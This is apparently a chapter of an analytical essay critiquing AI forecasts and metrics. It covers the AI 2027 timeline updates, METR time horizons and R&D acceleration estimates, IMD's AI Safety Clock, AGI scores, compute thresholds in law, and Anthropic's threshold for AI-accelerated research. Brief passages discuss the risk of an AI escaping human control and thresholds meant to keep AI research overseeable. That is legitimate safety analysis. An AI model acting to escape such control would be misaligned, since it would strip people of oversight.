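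This model passes the test that the 2025 model failed. Running it backwards from 2x in August 2026 gives about 1.1x in April 2025, which is close to what the authors believed at the time, and uplift in the model can never fall below 1. It also makes predictions that could soon prove wrong. With Kokotajlo's numbers, uplift should reach 3x in January 2027 and 5x in June. Checking this would require a better way to measure uplift than asking employees.

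#### Three methods that agree

The August update also forecasts from the leading AI company's revenue, and combines revenue, uplift and time horizons in a weighted average. Kokotajlo was struck that "all three AC [automated coder] extrapolation methods gave basically the same answer, independently", and says this makes him somewhat more confident.

The three methods aren't independent, even though they use different data. Each one sets the same quantity, the amount of computing power and software progress needed for an automated coder, and one shared model then calculates when AI will reach it. If that model is wrong about the growth of computing power, all three dates shift in the same direction. Kokotajlo also chose the inputs for all three. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admit they may have been subconsciously biased. They also admit that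 Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift numbers.

Three estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to only 1.25 independent ones, by the formula that section 2 applied to language models' answers. The real correlation is unknown, but the agreement deserves much less weight than it would if three separate teams had reached the same date.

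#### Grading the scenario

Kokotajlo also became more confident by comparing the real world with *AI 2027*. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Their averages ranged from 58% to 66% when they grouped predictions by category, but were 75% and 84% when they counted each prediction separately. By August, they put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

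In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 90% of the predicted pace, it would arrive in mid-2027, and at 58%, in the summer of 2028. So the choice of average can move the date by more than a year.

Some measures also matter more than others. The scenario's rapid takeoff depends on AI speeding up AI research, and that speed-up was much further behind than most of the other measures. The authors attribute this partly to having since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. Their largest miss was on how much public attention AI would get, and they now wonder whether they chose a bad measure of it. They deserve credit for publishing predictions specific enough to grade, but they also chose the measures and graded the results themselves, and an outside grader might have reached a different percentage.

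### The November 2026 revision

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI down. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The main reason was a METR report, published five days earlier, on how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

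*前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes METR's analysis of a combined score from many tests. The score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that. METR estimated the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also offered what it called a guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

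Lifland and his co-authors turned this into a 1.7x speed-up from AI, which fits 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. With a ratio of 1.1, the speed-up would be only 1.08x, and with 2.9 it would be 2.5x. If AI caused half of the acceleration instead of 80%, the central figure would be 1.45x. Outsiders can do little to narrow this range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

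Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November. The authors responded by keeping only the simulated futures that contained such a speed-up, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

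Discarding futures that don't match the evidence is correct if the model is right, but a surprise this large is also evidence against the model. Suppose you were 90% sure of the model in August, and thought that if it was wrong, a 1.7x speed-up by November had a 30% chance of happening. After seeing the speed-up, you should be only about 55% sure of the model. The authors discuss how the model might have gone wrong but don't reach strong conclusions. Their simpler extrapolations are useful here because most of them don't depend on the model.

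*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people reconsidering their timelines in response to the METR report. If ten forecasters move their dates earlier because of one report, their revisions still count as only one piece of evidence.

### A slow forecast and a sceptical one

In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon on METR's tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year. She gave it a 20% chance of being below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of being above about 40 hours. In March she published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

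Her forecast was clearly defined and started from a measurement, the roughly five-hour horizon of Opus 4.5. Extending the long-run trend would have given somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 in case growth had sped up. Reaching 24 hours in 13 months implies a doubling time of 5.6 months. Her 40 hours implies 4.3 months, which is about what Kokotajlo and Lifland adopted as their central estimates in April. A four-month doubling time would have given 46 hours.

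Her 60% range of 15 to 40 hours was also too narrow. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was so wide that measurement error alone, taken at face value, would produce a range about as wide as hers, leaving no room for uncertainty about growth. The errors partly cancel, though, when METR compares models on the same tasks. Her range understates uncertainty, as fixing α at 10% does, but less severely.

Within weeks of the forecast, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that her numbers were much too conservative. Todd found the same mistake in most recent AI forecasts. But METR's tasks at the time couldn't reliably distinguish a 24-hour horizon from a 40-hour one, so her forecast would have been hard to grade exactly even if she had waited until December.

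Naam (2026) is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, Naam calculates that extrapolations of METR's trend give 80% horizons 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario gives horizons 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

The horizons on METR's side of this comparison come from converting models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks into task lengths, not from direct measurement, so an error in the conversion would change the ratio. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also reports a gap between METR's tasks and randomly chosen work inside AI companies, but puts it at only a factor of 2 or 3. On software tasks whose results are easy to check, it finds horizons about 20 times longer than on METR's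 tasks, although its author had expected a factor of 4. A horizon therefore means little without a description of the tasks.

Even if the factor of 33 is right, the forecast progress may just come later. Thirty-three is about five doublings, so if horizons for real work double every four months, as METR's recent ones have, they would reach today's extrapolated level in about 20 months. Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continued for years, AI would take far longer to automate research than the curves suggest. But four months at one company is an even shorter record than the one *AI 2027* used for its faster doubling time.

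## Clocks, indices and composite scores

A time horizon at least has a unit, hours of skilled human work. Many other well-known figures about AI are composite indices, which combine several unlike things into one number. To build one, you choose indicators, convert them to a common scale, weight them, and combine them, usually by averaging.

Each of these steps can change the answer. Suppose you want to rank two AI companies on safety and have scores out of 100 for three indicators:

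| | Testing before release | Security against theft | Openness about incidents | Total, equal weights | Total, testing counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 67.5 |
| Company B | 50 | 70 | 70 | 63.3 | 60 |

B scores higher with equal weights, but A scores higher if testing counts for half and the other two indicators for a quarter each. Both weightings are reasonable, so you can't tell from the scores alone which is better. That depends on how much you think each indicator matters.

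The common scale can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a company's testing score is its days of testing as a percentage of the longest testing period in the industry, which is 100 days. If a third company then tests for 200 days, A's testing score drops from 90 to 45 and B's from 50 to 25. Even with testing counting for half, B now leads by 47.5 to 45, although neither has changed anything.

### IMD's AI Safety Clock

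IMD, a Swiss business school, publishes a clock on which midnight stands for disaster from "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that acts without human oversight and could do significant harm. IMD has moved the hands four times, each time closer to midnight.

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Some of IMD's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Rapid progress in language models, early signs of AI agents |
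| December 2024 | 26 | Better agents, ties between AI companies and armed forces |
| February 2025 | 24 | Cheap and powerful open models, deregulation |
| September 2025 | 20 | GPT-5, agents in large companies, humanoid robots, military AI |
| March 2026 | 18 | Four leading models in 25 days, agents in everyday software, military AI |

The clock still stood at 18 minutes in September 2026. According to IMD's *AI Safety Clock* page, the reading reflects three dimensions: sophistication (how well AI reasons), autonomy (how far it works without people) and execution (how much it can do in the physical world). A proprietary dashboard tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and experts add their judgement.

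At the clock's launch, IMD (2024) described midnight as the point when UAGI could inflict significant harm. A year later, IMD (2025) called it the moment when UAGI "could become uncontrollable or dangerously misaligned with human interests", although UAGI is uncontrolled by definition. Neither description includes a test for whether midnight has arrived. The "unit" field in the NUSAP notation would be empty, because a minute on the clock is not a length of time, a probability or a fixed amount of progress.

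The sizes of the moves are also hard to interpret. The clock advanced nine minutes in its first year and two in the next six months, which would suggest that the danger was growing less than half as fast as before. Yet IMD (2026) called the pace of model releases in those six months "relentless" and wrote that the weaponization of AI had entered "a dangerous new phase". A minute may count for more as midnight approaches, but IMD has published no such rule.

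An outsider could not reproduce any of the clock's moves, because IMD explains each dimension in words, without scores or weights. Access to the dashboard might not help much, because the number of news stories about AI also rises when journalists become more interested in it. IMD may also have counted one development twice. In September 2025 it wrote that agentic AI "has crossed from experimentation to mainstream deployment", and in March 2026 it called the same change the defining shift of the previous six months.

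Michael Wade, the professor who directs the centre responsible for the clock, says that effective regulation could slow or reverse it. In March IMD noted that the European Union had begun enforcing its AI law, with fines of up to 7% of a company's global revenue, and moved the clock forward anyway. The law may have limited the move to two minutes instead of three, or it may have made no difference. IMD expects the next move to depend on "certain thresholds", such as agents that work continuously across organizations with minimal human oversight. It sets no level for any of them, so it could defend almost any next reading.

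IMD defends the clock as a "metaphorical risk gauge" that signals a trend and predicts nothing. But IMD also contrasts its "more rigorous approach" with the probabilities given by people like Hinton, which it regards as speculative opinions, and cites research showing that combining independent assessments improves accuracy. That research concerns questions with a right answer. Hinton's guess is at least about an event that will either happen or not, whereas there is no right number of minutes for the clock to show.

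### The Doomsday Clock

IMD modelled its clock on the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has published since 1947. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) announced the closest setting so far, four seconds closer than the year before. AI was one of the reasons, alongside nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats.

The Doomsday Clock was first set at seven minutes to midnight, partly because that "looked good" to Martyl Langsdorf, the artist who drew it. According to the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, a board of 18 experts now meets twice a year to discuss events and decide the time. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, told The Walrus in *The Doomsday Clock* that nobody computes the time from data. The board judges whether humanity is safer or in more danger than in earlier years.

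That makes the direction of a move meaningful, but not its size. It also makes comparisons over long periods doubtful. The clock stood at two minutes to midnight in 1953, when it covered only nuclear weapons, and the Bulletin didn't add climate change until 2007. The claim that 2026 is closer to catastrophe than 1953 depends on a chain of judgements that different people made about different lists of dangers.

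Unlike IMD's clock, the Doomsday Clock has moved backward. By 2022 the Bulletin had moved it backward eight times and forward sixteen, and Bronson said that arms control agreements tend to move it back. Its safest setting, 17 minutes to midnight, followed the end of the Cold War in 1991. *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock* (Ball, 2023) compares the clock to a risk scale of 1 to 100 that never drops below 99. The comparison is about right on a 24-hour dial, since 17 minutes is 1.2% of a day.

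When the clock stood at three minutes to midnight, Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* argued that it measured nothing and left little room for things to get worse, and asked whether the Bulletin would eventually have to count in seconds. In 2020, the Bulletin set the clock to 100 seconds. In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), the nuclear policy expert Joseph Cirincione asks what it would mean to go from 89 seconds to 75.

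Cirincione would still keep the clock, because no other symbol has attracted as much attention. Alexandra Bell, who now heads the Bulletin, doubts that a written statement from a group of scientists would have the same global reach. That is a good reason to have a clock, but not to treat its setting as evidence. People do treat it that way, and Cirincione himself calls the clock "probably the most cited measure of nuclear risk". A government that wants to know whether nuclear war has become more likely will learn more from the Bulletin's written reasons, such as the approaching end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, than from the four-second change.

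### A percentage for general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten abilities, based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

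| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

This is a large improvement on a clock because anyone can see where the points come from, look up the tasks behind a mark, and dispute it. For example, GPT-5 was quick at reading, writing and arithmetic, but it got only 3 for speed because it was slow at tasks with images and sound or couldn't do them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to do their own grading and reach somewhat different totals, but they give no margin of error.

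*A Definition of AGI* takes its list of abilities from a theory not designed for AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts this as a strength, because people who make claims about AGI can't revise the list to suit themselves. But it points out that adapting human tests to machines, weighting the abilities and combining the scores still involve discretion.

Even the list of abilities involves choices. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces an earlier version of the theory with 16 broad abilities, in which storing and retrieving long-term memories are a single ability. Merging those two and weighting the resulting nine abilities equally would raise GPT-5's score to 61%. The 16 also include smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities because they want to measure a mind and not its sensors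 or motors. Adding six abilities to the original ten, with a zero for each, would lower GPT-5's score to 36%. Thompson's countdown to AGI includes physical tasks, which is one reason the two percentages can't be compared.

#### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

An average lets a high score in one ability make up for a low score in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights treat an AI scoring 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage the same as one scoring 90% on knowledge and 0% on speed. The first cannot retain anything new, which Reynolds considers a more basic failure than being slow. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and if that comparison is right, adding up the scores is the wrong formula.

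Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, each between 0 and 1, the formula is:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

The number p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. Since GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make the geometric mean zero, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive floor. The proposed index averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

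Fourati reports 58%, 16% and 24% for GPT-5 under three of the methods below. (The inputs add up to 58%, one point more than the total above.) The other rows apply the same formulas to the same ten scores.

| Method | GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 58% |
| Geometric mean, floor of 1% | 39% |
| Geometric mean, floor of 0.1% | 31% |
| Geometric mean, floor of one millionth | 16% |
| Geometric mean, no floor | 0% |
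| Average of M(p) for p from −1 to 1 | 24% |
| Average of M(p) for p from 0 to 1 | 46% |

Lowering the AI's score for storing memories from 0.1% of an adult's ability to one millionth halves the result, yet nobody can test whether an AI has one millionth of that ability. The 24% also depends on the chosen range of p. M(p) is close to zero for nearly all negative values of p, so including them cuts the average roughly in half.

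Fourati supports the 24% by noting that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is similarly close to the 6% it scored on another hard test. Two matches are weak evidence, especially because a percentage on a puzzle test depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles. Fourati is right to object to the ordinary mean, but the replacement has more arbitrary settings.

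Hendrycks and colleagues had already acknowledged that their weights are "one of many possible configurations" and that the total could mislead, since an AI that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They rightly recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total, though their own abstract gives numbers only for the totals.

GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean that AI had covered 57% of the distance. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, so a straight line would reach 100% in early 2029. But ten of the missing 43 points are for memory storage, where neither model scored anything. A new method might supply those points within a year, or they might take decades, and extending the line can't predict which.

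In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, replied that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus then based his argument on ten requirements from one of his bets instead of the definition he had helped write. In August, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5. A shared definition can settle such an argument only if people keep grading new models against it.

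### School grades for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies instead of models in its *AI Safety Index*. For the July 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on 33 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. A panel of independent experts used this evidence to assign letter grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. Two Chinese companies, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, failed.

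No company got more than a D for existential safety, the area that covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. Anthropic's overall C+ therefore depends on averaging that grade with better ones in other areas. If the overall grade were capped at the existential safety grade, Anthropic would have got a D at best. Someone choosing an employer might prefer the average, but a reader worried about extinction has good reason to look at the existential safety grade alone.

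Google DeepMind responded that its safety work went well beyond what the index captured. Such an index depends heavily on what companies disclose, so a company could improve its grade by publishing a policy it already follows. The institute acknowledged a related problem with the two failing grades. It noted that self-governance and information sharing are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies have less need for voluntary rules because China already regulates advanced AI.

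The institute publishes the indicators and the evidence behind them, so readers can dispute a particular grade. But the grades rate what companies do about risk, not how large the risk is, so a careful company could earn a B while building a very dangerous system.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the institute, has also proposed a number for the risk itself. The Guardian reported in May 2025 that he wanted AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", defined as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The name honours Arthur Compton, who approved the first nuclear test after putting the odds of a runaway fusion reaction at slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark's own figure was 90%, but the newspaper described it as the chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, which is a different event from escaping control. The probability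 also isn't a constant, since it depends on which AI people build and how they try to control it.

### An index fitted to data

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, avoids choosing a weight for each test by hand. It has to deal with the fact that AI models take different tests. If a weak model scores 80% on an easy test and a strong one scores 40% on a hard test, a simple average puts the weak model first. Epoch AI instead assumes that every model has a capability C, and that every test has a difficulty D and a slope s, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability:

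expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A computer then searches for the values of C, D and s that bring the expected scores as close as possible to the real ones. The scores of models tested on both the easy test and the hard one show how much harder the second is, which makes it possible to compare models tested on only one of them.

The fit determines only how far apart the models are, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It puts GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, at 161.7 and Claude Fable 5, from June, at 162.5. GPT-5.5 Pro's uncertainty range is about 159 to 165 and Fable 5's is similar, so their order is weak evidence of which is more capable. Both are clearly ahead of GPT-5 Pro, whose range has an upper end of 152.5.

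The formula also makes testable predictions. On a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1 (invented values), GPT-5 should score 50% and Fable 5 about 78%. If many real scores were far from the predictions, a single capability number would be a poor summary of what the models can do. IMD's clock and the AGI score can't be checked in a comparable way.

The index still depends on someone's judgement about which tests to include. If it includes many tests of mathematics and programming but few of memory, it will mostly reflect mathematics and programming. A model with an unusual mix of strengths can also get the same score as a more even one. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Fable 5's score of 162.5 does not mean that it is 8% more capable than GPT-5.

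A higher index score certainly does not make Fable 5 more dangerous by 8%. The index does not measure a model's goals, its users, or the defences of the people those users might attack. A company could remove every safeguard that stops a model from helping to make a biological weapon, and the model's score on a mathematics test would hardly change. A model that anyone can download can also have the same score as one that its developer runs behind filters and can switch off.

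## Numerical thresholds in laws, company policies and safety arguments

A score on a capability index can rise by any amount, but a law either applies to a model or it doesn't, so lawmakers and companies have to draw lines. They use three kinds of threshold:

- An administrative line exists because a rule needs a cut-off. Nobody thinks that people become wise enough to vote on the morning of their eighteenth birthday.
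- A proxy replaces something that is harder to measure. Police test drivers' blood alcohol because they can't easily measure impairment at the roadside.
- A danger point is a value at which the hazard itself changes. A bare sphere of pure uranium-235 can't sustain a chain reaction at 40 kilograms, but it can at 60.

Many rules combine a proxy with an administrative cut-off. The blood alcohol limit for driving is 0.05% in some countries and 0.08% in others, although the same blood alcohol level impairs drivers equally in both. Nearly all AI thresholds also combine the two, yet people often quote them as the points where danger begins.

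### Computation used in training

Three legal texts classify AI models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens in the training text. This gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

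| | US executive order (2023) | EU AI Act (2024) | California's SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| What crossing it triggers | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests | Notice to the European Commission, model evaluations, steps to reduce risk, incident reports, cybersecurity | A public report on each new model and reports of critical incidents; a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million |
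| Reason given for the number | None | Computation is "a relevant approximation for model capabilities" | None |
| How it can change | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 | The Commission can amend it | The legislature can amend it, with yearly advice from a state department |

The executive order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations was to apply only until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions. The order also set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so its drafters can't have thought that danger begins at one fixed amount of computation. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, kept the 10²⁶ threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts the leading model of 2023 just above the European threshold and below the American one.

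Under the EU AI Act, crossing the threshold creates only a presumption that a model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can put a model below the threshold in the same category. The category's name makes the threshold easy to misread as proof of systemic risk.

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. He wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. That would be a good objection to a claim that danger begins at 10²⁶, but the bill's supporters only needed to believe that the most expensive models were a sensible place to start. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also uses the 10²⁶ threshold.

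#### How the proxy weakens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Five months after Llama 3.1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which outperformed Llama 3.1 on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for its training, less than a tenth of Llama's total and a third of the European threshold.

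Epoch AI researchers estimated that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. If that rate has continued since the executive order of October 2023, about 4 × 10²⁴ operations would now achieve the performance that required 10²⁶ then. At the ends of the interval, the figure would be 6 × 10²³ or 1.6 × 10²⁵. The order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would therefore now correspond to a much more capable model than it did in 2023.

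None of the three texts counts the computation a model uses at run time, when it answers a question. DeepSeek built its R1 model from V3 by training it to reason at length before answering. By DeepSeek's figures, this raised the score on a competition mathematics exam from 39% to 80%. The further training took little computation compared with V3's, and much of the gain depended on the long reasoning at run time.

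Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relation between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments have not justified the numbers they chose. She points out, for example, that a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms the older Falcon model with 180 billion. She recommends adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using an index that combines computation with other measures of risk, though someone would have to choose how to weight those measures.

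Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend the approach in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They largely accept that computation is a crude proxy, but argue that it is the best available first filter. A developer can calculate it before training starts, an outsider can check it, and a threshold based on it spares small companies because large amounts of computation are expensive. They would use it to choose which models to examine more closely, and then test those models to decide what precautions each one needs.

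Efficiency gains are also less of a problem if dangerous abilities appear first in the most expensive models. A regulator who examines those models gets some warning before cheaper ones catch up, but the warning is useful only if the regulator can then act on the cheaper models. The EU AI Act gives the Commission that power, while California would need a new law.

The defence works for a filter that somebody keeps up to date. It doesn't support the claim that a model is safe because its developer used fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train it, or dangerous because the developer used more.

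### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic has a threshold that is closer to the danger it is meant to catch, which is AI speeding up AI research until people can't keep up with the consequences. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet it. One is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

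- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities".
- The rate must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
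- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

The policy defines "double". If developers normally triple both the amount of computation they use and the efficiency with which they use it each year, a year's progress is a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of that progress in one year, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. A reader who thought it meant twice nine, or 18-fold, would conclude that the threshold had been met at about 1.3 times the normal rate.

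It also doesn't mean doubling what researchers produce. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026 because readers could have understood the original wording either way. The two readings differ a lot. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. If writing code was half of a researcher's work and AI made that half eight times as fast, the research overall would go only 1.8 times as fast.

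The policy doesn't specify how to measure "aggregate capabilities", and words like "plausible" and "substantially" require judgement. Two careful people with the same data could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

#### Below the line, therefore low risk?

Anthropic has also argued that risk is low because AI cannot yet fully automate research. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a survey of how employees used the model. METR (2026) found this evidence inadequate. The survey's sample was small, its framing and answer options were poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before it could do all of it. METR still agreed with the conclusion because evidence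 from after the model's release supported it.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of the same document. There, its central estimate was just under 2, and it considered a value above 2 plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

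No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "less than two", though true of the estimate, was much less informative than "about two" would have been, as METR pointed out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A model can cross this threshold without the risk changing much.

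#### METR's estimate

METR's November assessment is the best outside evidence on the threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise them.

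The public part of the case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined score whose growth rose from about 15 to about 29 points a year, where a doubling would have needed 30. If you treat METR's central ratio of 1.9 as the median and accept its 95% interval, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio was above 2.

The choice of models also changes the result. METR got 1.4 with models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. The case for a lasting speed-up depends on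 internal models that outsiders can't test.

The baseline also matters, because Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at double the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had come from causes other than AI, and METR also thinks that non-AI factors probably contributed to the faster progress late that year. If Anthropic had sustained 20 points a year without AI's help, the 29 points would be only 1.45 times the baseline.

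A ratio of points per year also assumes that each point represents the same amount of progress. That gets harder to check as models approach the maximum score on more of the tests, which METR says is happening. Even an exact ratio would describe only tasks with clear criteria for success. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits that qualification and says that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

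METR had more evidence than it could publish because Anthropic redacted some of it, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers would need this material to judge how much of the speed-up came from AI, so they have to rely largely on METR's reputation when assessing its guess of about 80%. METR explains that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the matter for every reader. METR took no payment from Anthropic. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer there, and that its willingness to criticize redactions might affect its future access.

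*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the public assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and didn't see the redacted evidence. She also calculated how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so if labour and computing power matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find.

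Cotra says that the figure of 10 is very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. Under that assumption, labour has an exponent of 0.5 in the formula, so a 2.5-fold improvement in algorithms requires researchers to be 2.5², or about 6, times as fast. With an exponent of 0.7 they must be just under 4 times as fast, and with 0.3 they must be 21 times as fast. She notes that Anthropic's staff report a similar speed-up of about 12 times, but METR's own research has found that people estimate such speed-ups poorly.

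#### Met on expectation

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. The third version declares the threshold met because of "what we expect from future models" and how fast the company is progressing overall, not because of anything Anthropic had observed in its current models. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

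The two documents don't contradict each other, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. It is also reasonable to take expectations into account, because benchmark scores measure only existing models. A company that waited for two years of clear data would have more accurate evidence but might take precautions two years late.

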